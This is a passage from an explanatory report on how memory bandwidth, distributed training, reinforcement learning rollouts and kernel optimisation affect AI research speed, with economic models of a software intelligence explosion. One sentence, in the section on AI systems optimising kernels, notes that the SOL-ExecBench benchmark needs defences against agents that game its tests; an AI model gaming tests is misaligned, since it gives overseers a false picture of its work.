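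*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary training with DiLoCo, whose groups exchanged data every 30 steps, on models of up to 10 billion weights. At 10 billion weights, DiLoCo's error was 0.19 percent lower than ordinary training's with two groups and 0.29 percent higher with four. Using more groups increased the error, but the gap narrowed as models grew. DiLoCo also worked well with larger batches, so it reduces the number of steps as well as the traffic.

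Charles and colleagues simulated training a 405-billion-weight model across several data centres. They found that ordinary training needed a 126-gigabit-per-second connection to spend half its time computing. DiLoCo needed 2 gigabits per second when the groups exchanged data every 100 steps.

The original method still sends all its data at once. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) explains that a later version spreads the exchange over time and lets the chips keep training during it, but a slow or broken group can still hold up the others. In the newest version, groups no longer have to wait for one another. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google used it to train a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods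 over the same distances. In tests with Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training.

Training across distant sites could matter a great deal to a company with a fixed stock of chips, since the chips are probably in many places. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt training run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt data centres first. Google has also mixed two generations of TPUs in one run without losing quality.

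DiLoCo does not reduce the traffic inside each group, however. Chips that share a copy of the model must still combine results in every layer, and each copy still takes its steps one after another. The latency floor falls only if the run needs fewer steps. The public evidence on DiLoCo also comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that few studies have tested how well the resulting models perform after further training.

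### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason and carry out tasks. A program or another model grades each round of the model's attempts, the training program updates the weights, and the next round has to use the new weights.

The model writes its attempts by decoding, so this step has the same speed limits as any other decoding. Grading and training can process all the tokens of a finished attempt in parallel, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains.

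Several groups have measured how much training time is spent generating attempts. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), reports its own measurements and cites earlier ones of roughly 70, 85 and over 90 percent. *EfficientRollout* (2026) and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) give figures for small open models, and *History Rhymes* (2025) gives figures for models whose outputs can reach 32,000 tokens or more.

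| Source | What the model was doing | Share of time spent writing attempts |
|---|---|---|
| *Rollout Efficiency* | Ordinary workload | 49% |
| *Rollout Efficiency* | Long reasoning | 58% |
| *EfficientRollout* | Training a 7-billion-weight model | 58–71% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Reasoning, 8 billion weights | 81% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Reasoning, 30 billion weights, mixture of experts | 87% |
| *History Rhymes* | Code, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
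| *History Rhymes* | Mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% |

The share of training time spent generating attempts tends to grow with their length. If that share is 95 percent, even an instant weight update would make the whole process only about 5 percent faster. *SortedRL* (2026) attributes the limit on generation speed mainly to HBM bandwidth and puts one round of attempts by a 32-billion-weight model at 15 to 20 minutes.

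Much of the time is spent waiting for a few long attempts. In one round that EfficientRollout measured, half the attempts finished within 10 seconds and 99 percent within 30, but the last took about 123. For the last three quarters of the round, at most 1 percent of the attempts were still running, so the batch was small and most of the arithmetic capacity was idle. History Rhymes found the same problem across GPUs, where the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76 percent of the round. Training could start without the slowest attempts, but according to History Rhymes, it is critical for accuracy that each update waits for all its attempts.

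Communication between the chips that do the training is easier to reduce. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) finds that, for a 7-billion-weight model, about 95 percent of the entries in the updates workers exchange are zero. Sending only the nonzero entries cut the data per exchange from 30 GB to 2.4 GB. Exchanging updates only every eight steps, as in DiLoCo, brought the total reduction to more than a hundredfold.

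Larger batches can reduce the number of rounds, but reinforcement learning has a critical batch size too. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), larger batches reduced the number of updates almost in proportion, but this pattern did not hold at batch settings of 2,048 and 4,096.

The remaining rounds set a minimum time that depends on how long each attempt takes. CantoneseLLM v2's smaller model needed 400 rounds. If every round has to wait for one attempt of maximum length, 400 rounds take at least this long:

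| Longest attempt | At 60 tokens per second | At 750 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 2.5 days | 4.7 hours |
| 1 million tokens | 77 days | 6 days |

GPT-5 used up to a million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour, so attempts this long are realistic for an AI researcher in training. At ordinary speeds, the run would take more than twice as long as the pretraining example on 100,000 H100s. Adding chips to run more attempts in parallel would not shorten the run. To do that, the developer would have to speed up each copy, find a way to learn from fewer rounds, or train on shorter tasks. Attempts that include real experiments would take even longer, because the model would have to wait for the results.

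## How software reduces data movement

Decode determines how fast an AI researcher thinks and takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning. The KV cache limits how many AI researchers fit on the chips. Software that moves less data per token would therefore help almost every part of the loop, and it works on existing chips. Several of the best methods do extra arithmetic to avoid memory traffic, which is worthwhile when the arithmetic units are mostly idle.

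### Fewer trips to memory

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as a matrix multiplication. In the simplest software, each kernel reads its inputs from HBM and writes its result back, even if the next kernel needs that result immediately. Programmers can avoid this round trip by fusing several kernels into one program that keeps the intermediate results on the chip.

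Attention has benefited greatly from this. For a text of N tokens, it computes a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax function then turns each token's scores into shares that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Between these steps, the standard program writes the whole N × N table of scores to HBM and reads it back.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) computes attention without storing the table of attention scores. Its kernel loads a block of keys and values small enough for on-chip memory, computes the scores for that block, and adds the result to a running total. Softmax needs the sum over all the keys, which isn't available until the last block, so the kernel keeps a running sum and rescales the earlier total as new blocks arrive. The result is the same as the standard program's, apart from rounding. The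 kernel recomputes the scores for the backward pass of training instead of storing them.

In a test with GPT-2 on an A100, this took 13 percent more arithmetic but was almost six times as fast:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| HBM traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

The gain for a whole model is smaller because attention is only part of the work. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as common implementations, and BERT-large 15 percent faster than the previous speed record.

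FlashAttention's HBM traffic grows in proportion to N² × d² ÷ M, where d is the length of a key and M is the size of the on-chip memory. The FlashAttention paper also proves that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every size of on-chip memory. A company with a fixed stock of chips can't increase M, so any large further reduction in traffic would probably have to come from approximations.

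On newer chips, HBM often no longer limits this step. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlashAttention-4* that the B200's matrix units are twice as fast as the H100's, while its on-chip memory delivers the same number of bytes per clock cycle. Each B200 core can do 8,192 matrix operations per cycle but only 16 exponentials. A typical block of attention needs 2,048 cycles of matrix arithmetic, 2,048 cycles of exponentials and 1,536 cycles of on-chip memory reads, so the kernel has to do all three at once. FlashAttention-4 also computes some exponentials on other arithmetic units and reaches up to 71 percent of the chip's peak speed.

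*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) improved on FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3 percent. In one test, the matrix units were busy for 2,048 of 2,125 cycles, so removing all the remaining idle time would make that kernel only about 3.7 percent faster.

These results apply to prefill and training. In decode, each copy processes one new token at a time, so its table of scores is tiny and keeping it on the chip saves little traffic. Most of the traffic comes from the weights and the KV cache, which the chip must still read from HBM.

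### Fewer bytes per number

Quantisation reduces that traffic by storing numbers in fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so each group of numbers shares a scale factor that fits those values to the group's range. At 4 bits, the weights of Llama-3-70B shrink from 140 GB to about 35 GB and fit on a single H100. Reading them takes a quarter of the time, which raises the limit for a single copy from 24 to about 95 tokens per second.

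Compressing a trained model takes little compute. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes a method called GPTQ that compresses a model with 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits per weight in a few GPU-hours, with little loss of accuracy. Another method, AWQ, protects the small fraction of weights that affect the output most.

The intermediate results that pass between layers are harder to compress than the weights. In models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, a few positions hold values around a hundred times as large as the others, and a scale wide enough to include them rounds most other values to almost zero. One remedy, SmoothQuant, divides the large values by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant, which leaves the product unchanged. If a developer compresses only the weights, the chip moves fewer bytes but still does its arithmetic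 in 16 bits.

Scale factors also take up space and have to be moved with the data. *MpFA* (2026), a study of attention with mixed 4-bit and 8-bit numbers on Blackwell GPUs, explains that each format has its own requirements for scale factors and for where the matrix units get their inputs. The format with the highest peak speed is therefore not always the fastest in practice.

### A smaller cache

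For AI researchers with long contexts, compressing the cache matters much more than compressing the weights. Attention uses many "heads", each of which captures different relationships in the text. Originally, every head stored its own keys and values, but in grouped-query attention, several heads share one set. Llama-3-70B has 64 heads but only 8 sets, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would be without sharing. Llama-2-7B, which doesn't share, has a larger cache than Llama-3-70B despite having a tenth as many weights.

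DeepSeek's models achieve their roughly tenfold reduction with latent attention instead. They store one compressed list of numbers per token and can derive the keys and values for all their heads from it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that quality is comparable to or better than with separate keys and values. Latent attention replaces shared keys, so developers can't combine the two reductions. They normally have to choose either design before training.

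Quantisation, by contrast, can shrink the cache of an existing model. Tomar, Hooper and colleagues (2025), in *XQUANT*, measured how much this harms Llama-3.1-8B, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The table applies their compression ratios to the rack of 72 B200s from the earlier example, which runs Llama-3-70B with 100,000 tokens of context per copy:

| Bits per cached number | Cache per copy (GB) | Copies in the rack | Tokens per second for the rack | Perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B |
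|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32.8 | 378 | 16,000 | 6.24 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 1,413 | 59,000 | 6.31 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 1,917 | 80,000 | 6.59 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 2,736 | 114,000 | 9.95 |

A 4-bit cache nearly quadruples the number of copies with hardly any loss of quality, whereas halving the size of the weights added only 5 percent. Each copy still generates about 42 tokens per second because the memory is still full. Without shared keys, each 16-bit cache would take 262 GB and the rack would hold 45 copies, so sharing keys and storing the cache in 4 bits together increase the number of copies about 31-fold.

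The losses grow quickly below 4 bits. On a set of long-text tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's average score was 48.5 with the full cache, 48.4 at 4 bits, 47.2 at 3 bits and 39.9 at 2 bits.

### Recomputing the cache

Tomar and colleagues' XQuant stores the input to each layer and recomputes the keys and values whenever the model needs them. In models without shared keys, this input takes up half as much space as the keys and values, and rounding it reduces accuracy less. The cache becomes 7.7 times smaller than a 16-bit one, while perplexity rises by less than 0.1. Inputs to neighbouring layers are very similar, so a second version stores only the differences between them and makes the cache 10 to 12.5 times smaller.

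In models with shared keys, the input is larger than the keys and values together. XQuant therefore has to compress the input first, and for the same number of bits it saves no more space than ordinary quantisation. But it is more accurate, with a perplexity of 7.74 for Llama-3.1-8B at 2 bits, compared with 9.95 for ordinary quantisation.

With XQuant, however, the chip has to recompute the keys and values of the whole context for every new token. Tomar and colleagues calculate that an H100 can do this while it loads the weights, but only up to 2,300 tokens of context for Llama-2-7B and 40,600 for Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama-3-70B with 100,000 tokens of context, recomputation would take about 3.4 × 10¹³ operations per new token, 240 times as many as the computation with the weights. The rack could then produce at most about 5,400 tokens per second, a third of what it could produce without compression.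 XQuant is therefore more useful for short contexts than for an AI researcher that keeps a large body of code in its context.

### Reading less of the cache

Sparse attention keeps the whole cache in memory but reads only the parts that seem relevant to the next token. Tomar and colleagues describe Loki, a method that uses shortened versions of the keys to find the most important keys and then loads only those in full. Dao and colleagues built a version of FlashAttention that skips whole blocks of scores and was two to four times as fast as the exact version.

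If each token on the rack needed only a tenth of the cache, and finding the right tenth took no time, the limit for each copy would rise from 42 to about 230 tokens per second. Delays between GPUs would probably keep the actual speed well below that. The number of copies would stay at 378, because the rest of the cache has to remain in memory in case a later token needs it. Sparse attention therefore makes each copy faster, but a company that wants to run more copies needs cache compression. Sparse attention also risks skipping important information.

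### More tokens per read

Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check in a single pass, spreads each read over several tokens. The large model keeps the drafts up to the first mistake and replaces the wrong token with its own. If each draft has a probability a of being right and the small model drafts k tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is:

tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

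With four drafts and an 80 percent chance for each, this comes to 3.4 tokens. More drafts could not raise the average above five. Drafting also takes time, which may partly explain why Erdil estimates that in practice the method can up to double speed, with no increase in cost or loss of quality. The method spreads both memory reads and latency over several tokens, but doesn't reduce arithmetic.

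Speculative decoding has an advantage over batching for long contexts because all the drafts for one copy share a cache, so one read is enough for all of them.

Some developers use multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead so that it doesn't need a separate drafting model. Diffusion language models write a whole block at once, starting from blank or random tokens and improving all of them over several passes. Suppose a block of 64 tokens takes 16 passes. The chip then reads the weights once for every four tokens, but it does 16 times as much arithmetic per token as in ordinary decode. This works well when the chip runs a single copy, because its arithmetic units would otherwise be almost idle, but much less well when it runs a full batch.

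### When AI systems do the optimising

AI systems already do some of this work. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The system found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into pieces, which sped up one of Gemini's training kernels by 23 percent. Total training time fell by only 1 percent, which implies that the kernel accounted for about a twentieth of it. The system also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5 percent and improved job scheduling enough to recover 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

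A later update, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the system took two days to find better rules for deciding which data a cache should keep. Similar work had taken people months.

In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 optimise attention for the B200, a harder test because experts had already spent months on it. The agent worked for seven days without human help, explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 successive versions. Its best kernel was up to 3.5 percent faster than NVIDIA's own and up to 10.5 percent faster than FlashAttention-4. Adapting the kernel to shared keys took another 30 minutes. The largest single gain came from always computing the scale factor for the kernel's running total, which was faster than checking whether the total needed rescaling.

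Kernels that experts have studied less have more room for improvement. The same agent produced a kernel for linear attention, an alternative to ordinary attention, that ran up to 4.1 times as fast as the standard version. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that kernels written by AI agents for a contest ran between 1.12 and 29.68 times as fast as the five baselines. A kernel that can be made 30 times as fast was using at most a thirtieth of what the chip could do, so the largest speedups partly reflect weak baselines. Agents given directions by human experts did better than fully autonomous ones.

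In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents wrote every kernel without manual tuning and used about 1.9 billion tokens. If all of these were output tokens, the example rack would need about 33 hours to generate them with an uncompressed cache. That is little computing time for kernels that a company could then run on all its chips.

Comparing kernels with the hardware's theoretical limits shows how much room for improvement remains. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) contains 235 problems from 124 AI models and scores each kernel by how much of the gap between a baseline and the hardware limit it closes. An AI agent's median score was 0.732, though the benchmark needs defences against agents that game the tests. *SOLAR* (2026) compares the best measured times for nearly 4,000 workloads with the theoretical minimum, and finds that they average 10 to 36 times the minimum, depending on the type of kernel.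 Kernels are unlikely to close these gaps completely, since small ones spend much of their time on fixed delays, but the gaps are far larger than the few percent left to gain in the best attention kernels.

### Where the savings run out

All of these methods help a chip use a larger share of its arithmetic capacity, and that share cannot exceed 100 percent. With 100,000 tokens of context, Llama-3-70B needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token for the weights and 2.6 × 10¹¹ for attention. The rack could produce about 450,000 tokens per second if its arithmetic units never waited for data, 28 times its output with an uncompressed cache.

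Each method also reduces how much the others can gain. A 4-bit cache raises the rack's output from 16,000 to 59,000 tokens per second. Speculative decoding with 3.4 tokens per pass could then raise it to about 200,000, ignoring the time spent on drafting. But the large model would process five tokens for every 3.4 it keeps, so the rack would be using about two thirds of its arithmetic capacity. Further reductions in data movement could then raise output by at most another 50 percent.

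Some methods also raise the ceiling. Doing the arithmetic in 8 bits would roughly double it, and sparse attention would remove much of the arithmetic for attention. Without any of the attention arithmetic, the ceiling would be nearly 1.3 million tokens per second, about 80 times the original output. These gains are also limited, because numbers can't shrink much below 4 bits without harming the model, and sparse attention can't save more time than attention takes.

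A factor of 28 is just under five doublings, and Forethought thinks it takes about five to double the pace of progress. If efficiency gains came only from reducing data movement, they would run out at about the point where progress had become twice as fast. A software intelligence explosion would need many more doublings, which would have to come from algorithms that need less computation.

Many algorithms that save arithmetic also reduce data movement. If a better model solves a problem in 25,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 50,000, it needs half as many forward passes, reads the weights half as often and builds a shorter cache. An equally capable but smaller model with fewer layers saves both arithmetic and memory. These savings must have a limit, but nobody knows where it is.

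### Algorithms that suit the chips

Better algorithms may still need more bandwidth than existing chips have. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Neural networks made slow progress for decades until researchers began running them on GPUs. Today's language models suit GPUs well because training them consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which GPUs can do in parallel.

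Attention research partly supports Hooker's argument. By 2022, researchers had proposed many approximate attention methods whose arithmetic grew almost in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. Dao and colleagues observed that many of these methods ran no faster than standard attention and never came into wide use, mainly because their designers had counted operations and ignored memory traffic. But some ran faster than FlashAttention on texts longer than about 1,000 tokens.

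Sparse models face a similar problem. A chip could in principle skip every weight that equals zero, but GPUs exploit zeros poorly when they are in irregular places. Hardware can make good use of a regular pattern, such as two zeros in every group of four weights, but this gives developers less freedom to choose which weights to remove.

Data movement matters more when the stock of chips is fixed. Suppose an algorithm keeps an H100's arithmetic units and memory equally busy, and a new algorithm does a tenth of the arithmetic but moves as many bytes. The new algorithm would run no faster, so AI researchers who judged algorithms by their speed on those chips would have little reason to adopt it. The memory wall can therefore slow software progress by ruling out some of the best ideas, even if the algorithms that researchers do adopt run efficiently. No one has measured how many good ideas it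 rules out.

Part of the lottery depends on software, though, and AI systems can change that part quickly. Linear attention replaces the growing KV cache with a record of fixed size, which would remove the main limit on the number of copies if models using it were equally capable. Chen and colleagues' agent made a kernel for this kind of attention up to 4.1 times as fast, so the existing software had made linear attention look slower than it needed to be. With agents that can write a fast kernel in days, researchers could give many more unusual designs a fair test, though designs that need more bandwidth than the chips have would still be at a disadvantage.

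## Whether fixed computing power caps the pace of research

Agents that can write a fast kernel in days make unusual designs easier to test, but finding out which designs work still requires training models. Those experiments run on the same chips as the AI researchers who propose them. A company with a fixed stock of chips and a million AI researchers might have far more ideas than it could test.

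In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls limited computing power the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. He presents the argument as an exchange between a sceptic and an optimist. The sceptic points out that machine learning researchers have to run experiments to learn what works. The optimist replies that AI researchers would keep progress fast by getting more out of each experiment. The sceptic answers that ideas get harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments than the last, and that progress on fixed chips has to slow down once experiments are as efficient as they can be.

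Experiments already use most of the computing power that goes into research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90 percent for experiments.

### A formula with a ceiling

To make the objection precise, Davidson borrows a formula that economists use for output from two inputs:

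Y = [aK^p + (1 − a)L^p]^(1/p)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for research and L is the amount of research labour, human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The number a is the weight on compute, and p measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − p), instead of p.

If p is negative, the term L^p shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the compute term. The pace of research then approaches a ceiling of a^(1/p) × K, which more, smarter or faster researchers cannot raise. With a = 0.5, the ceiling is 32 times today's pace at p = −0.2 and about 6 times at p = −0.4. At p = 0, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a) and the pace has no ceiling, but with a = 0.5, a hundred times as much labour makes progress only ten times as fast.

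| Research labour (today = 1) | Pace at p = −0.4 | Pace at p = −0.2 | Pace at p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | unlimited |

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of p for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI based its case for a bottleneck on one of these estimates. The economists Oberfield and Raval found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a p of about −0.4. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, but argued that if the figure were similar, a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold.

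### What data movement does to the ceiling

The ceiling is proportional to K, which counts only the compute that experiments can use. Halving K halves the ceiling, from 32 to 16 at p = −0.2 and from about 6 to 3 at p = −0.4. Software that doubles utilisation would raise the ceiling at p = −0.2 from 32 to 64.

The formula measures everything relative to today, so it already includes the time that today's chips spend waiting for data. If experiments now run at 40 percent of peak arithmetic speed, perfect utilisation would multiply usable compute by 2.5 and raise the ceiling from 32 to 80. Further increases would have to come from experiments that need less computation.

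With today's amount of labour, losing half the usable compute slows progress by about 30 percent. If p is negative, this slowdown approaches 50 percent as labour grows. At p = 0 the slowdown stays at 29 percent however much labour there is, so the lost compute slows progress without capping it.

Memory limits on the AI researchers matter less if fixed computing power caps the pace of research. With p = −0.2 and 100,000 times today's labour, losing half of the researchers because their KV caches don't fit in memory would slow progress by 6.5 percent, while losing half of the usable compute for experiments would slow it by 47 percent. The two losses are hard to separate in practice because many experiments consist largely of decode and have the same memory limits as the researchers.

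### The returns condition

A ceiling on the pace would not by itself tell us whether progress accelerates before reaching it. That depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the research workforce grows. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes this with a standard formula from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(−β) × E^λ

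A is software efficiency and E is research effort. A larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means extra effort adds more progress. Their ratio, r = λ ÷ β, is the return to research. If r is above 1, doubling the total research input more than doubles software efficiency.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers, so E is proportional to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. In Forethought's toy model, r is about 1.7 when each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, and about 0.6 when each takes three times as many.

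The evidence on r is limited. Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure the gain from each change. These data give an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a value above 1 is possible but not the best guess. The median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software were all above 1, but each relied on a single average growth rate.

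In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Davidson, use later estimates for three subfields of AI, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent intervals for two of the three include values below 1. Using the averages and assuming no other obstacles, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

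They also warn that these estimates may be too high for a fixed stock of chips. Computing power grew rapidly in the years the data cover, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have needed the extra chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r.

### Constant losses and growing losses

If data movement wastes the same share of the chips' capacity in every round, the growth rate is lower by a constant factor, but λ, β and r are unchanged. A loss that halved the growth rate throughout would stretch Chan and colleagues' 17 months to 34, but growth would still accelerate.

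A loss that grows with each round, however, can keep the loop from accelerating. If an algorithm halves the arithmetic in a task but not the data movement, the chips may run 1.6 times as much research instead of twice as much. If each doubling of efficiency, counted in arithmetic, multiplies the research the chips can do by m, the loop accelerates only if r × log₂(m) is greater than 1.

| Return to research (r) | Smallest m that keeps the loop accelerating | Loss per doubling that would stop the acceleration |
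|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 11 percent |
| 1.4 | 1.64 | 18 percent |
| 1.9 | 1.44 | 28 percent |

So a fairly small loss is enough to reverse the result if it compounds. But AI researchers would almost certainly notice such a loss. At 18 percent per doubling, chip utilisation would fall from 40 percent to 5.5 percent after ten doublings.

The roofline rule suggests that the loss would come suddenly. If the arithmetic in an experiment takes four times as long as the data movement, and the chip does both at once, the first two halvings of the arithmetic each double the speed, but the third has no effect. From then on, only algorithms that reduce data movement make the experiment faster.

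Decode with long contexts is already past that point. On the rack of B200s described earlier, halving the size of a model's weights without changing its cache made room for only 5 percent more copies. If all progress were of this kind, r would have to be above 14 for the loop to accelerate, but many better algorithms also reduce data movement.

### Whether experiments get cheaper

The returns condition above counts only labour, and becomes much harder to meet when experiments are included as a second, fixed input. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) substitute the production function into the growth formula to find when software progress would explode. If p is negative, research effort can't grow beyond a limit, so an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as the software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible,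 since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI.

Even at p = 0, where there is no ceiling, fixed compute reduces the return to research to labour's share of it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), puts compute's weight at about two thirds. Fixing compute would then cut the return to about a third of its original value. An r of 1.4, for example, would fall to about 0.5. Because that is below 1, progress would slow down, even though it could in principle become arbitrarily fast.

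One of Davidson's replies to the objection is that experiments don't have to stay fixed. What researchers need is a number of experiments, and better algorithms make each experiment cheaper. If software that is twice as efficient allows twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments, both inputs double and so does the output, whatever the value of p. The condition goes back to r being above 1:

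| What better software increases | p below 0 | p = 0 | p above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | Explosion only if ideas get easier to find | r × (1 − a) above 1 | r above 1 |
| Researchers and experiments equally | r above 1 | r above 1 | r above 1 |

*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* similarly points out that the production function describes what a given mix of inputs produces at one moment, and leaves out how the resulting ideas make the same chips more productive later. A ceiling of 6 or 32 times today's pace therefore rises as experiments come to need less compute. These efficiency gains must shrink as algorithms approach the limits of the hardware.

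The memory wall weakens this reply to some extent, because an algorithm that saves only arithmetic does not speed up a memory-bound experiment. When p is negative, the slower-growing input eventually sets the pace. If the number of experiments grew by a factor of only 1.5 with each doubling of efficiency, the loop would behave in the long run as if the number of researchers also grew by 1.5, which is too little for acceleration at an r of 1.4.

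A sceptic can also object that the experiments that matter are the ones close in size to the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu express the number of these experiments as research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run, times a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. A better algorithm makes the experiments and the frontier run more efficient by the same proportion, so the number of experiments stays the same. It would rise only if developers used less compute for frontier runs or got better at extrapolating from smaller experiments.

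Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn enough from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a company's compute. He also argues that the objection seems to imply a slowdown in algorithmic progress that has not happened. Frontier training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years.

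Past algorithmic advances offer some support for the sceptic's view, however. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed such advances and ran small tests. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply have scaled them up from smaller versions. Chan and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute. They also note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and they call the evidence on compute mixed.

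Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme model of the sceptic's case, in which an algorithm improves a system only if there is enough training compute to exploit it. With a fixed stock of chips, capabilities would stop improving however good the algorithms became. But they suggest that past advances may have worked best at large scale because computing power was growing quickly and researchers developed algorithms to use it, with no reason to look for any other kind. If the supply stopped growing, researchers might look for algorithms that suit the chips they have.

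Moving data between chips would also slow small experiments less. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run with a thousandth of the compute trains a model with about a thirtieth of the weights. The smaller model fits on far fewer chips, which spend less time exchanging results. If a company could learn what it needs from such runs, it could run more experiments on its chips than the reduction in arithmetic alone suggests.

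### From factories to AI labs

Most of Davidson's other replies concern how well estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. In the studies behind these estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, while a software intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also tend to cover short periods. Over longer periods, economists find values of p closer to zero, perhaps because companies invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory might take decades to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

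The studies also measure the effect of more workers, while an explosion would bring smarter and faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if everyone in the field were as good as its best people instead of its median ones. Their median answer was six times as fast. A sixfold speed-up is already slightly more than unlimited research labour could achieve with p = −0.4 and a = 0.5.

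Davidson finds a ceiling below ten implausible for similar reasons, and doubts one below 30. Very capable researchers could improve every part of the software, design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early, while a washing machine factory offers few comparable opportunities. There may also be several routes to better AI, such as building better tools around an existing model, and only one of them has to work without large experiments. He concludes that p most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, so compute would probably not block an explosion early on but could well do so later. He thinks the choice between these two values makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high, since the formula already gives a threefold difference in pace at a thousand times today's labour.

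Overall, he estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of an explosion despite the limits on compute. He defines an explosion as effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He offers the numbers very tentatively, and they rest partly on his intuition about how high the ceiling could be.

Besides p, the ceilings depend on the assumption that labour and compute are equally scarce today, which comes from setting a to 0.5 and both inputs to 1. If compute's weight is instead two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, the ceiling at p = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6. If the weight is 0.3, the ceiling rises to more than 400. The assumption would mislead a company that had today's chips but only one slow researcher. Treating its inputs as balanced, with p = −0.4, would imply that no amount of extra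 talent could make its progress more than six times as fast. Real AI companies, with the same chips and thousands of people, surely progress far more than six times as fast as that company would, so the ceiling would be too low.

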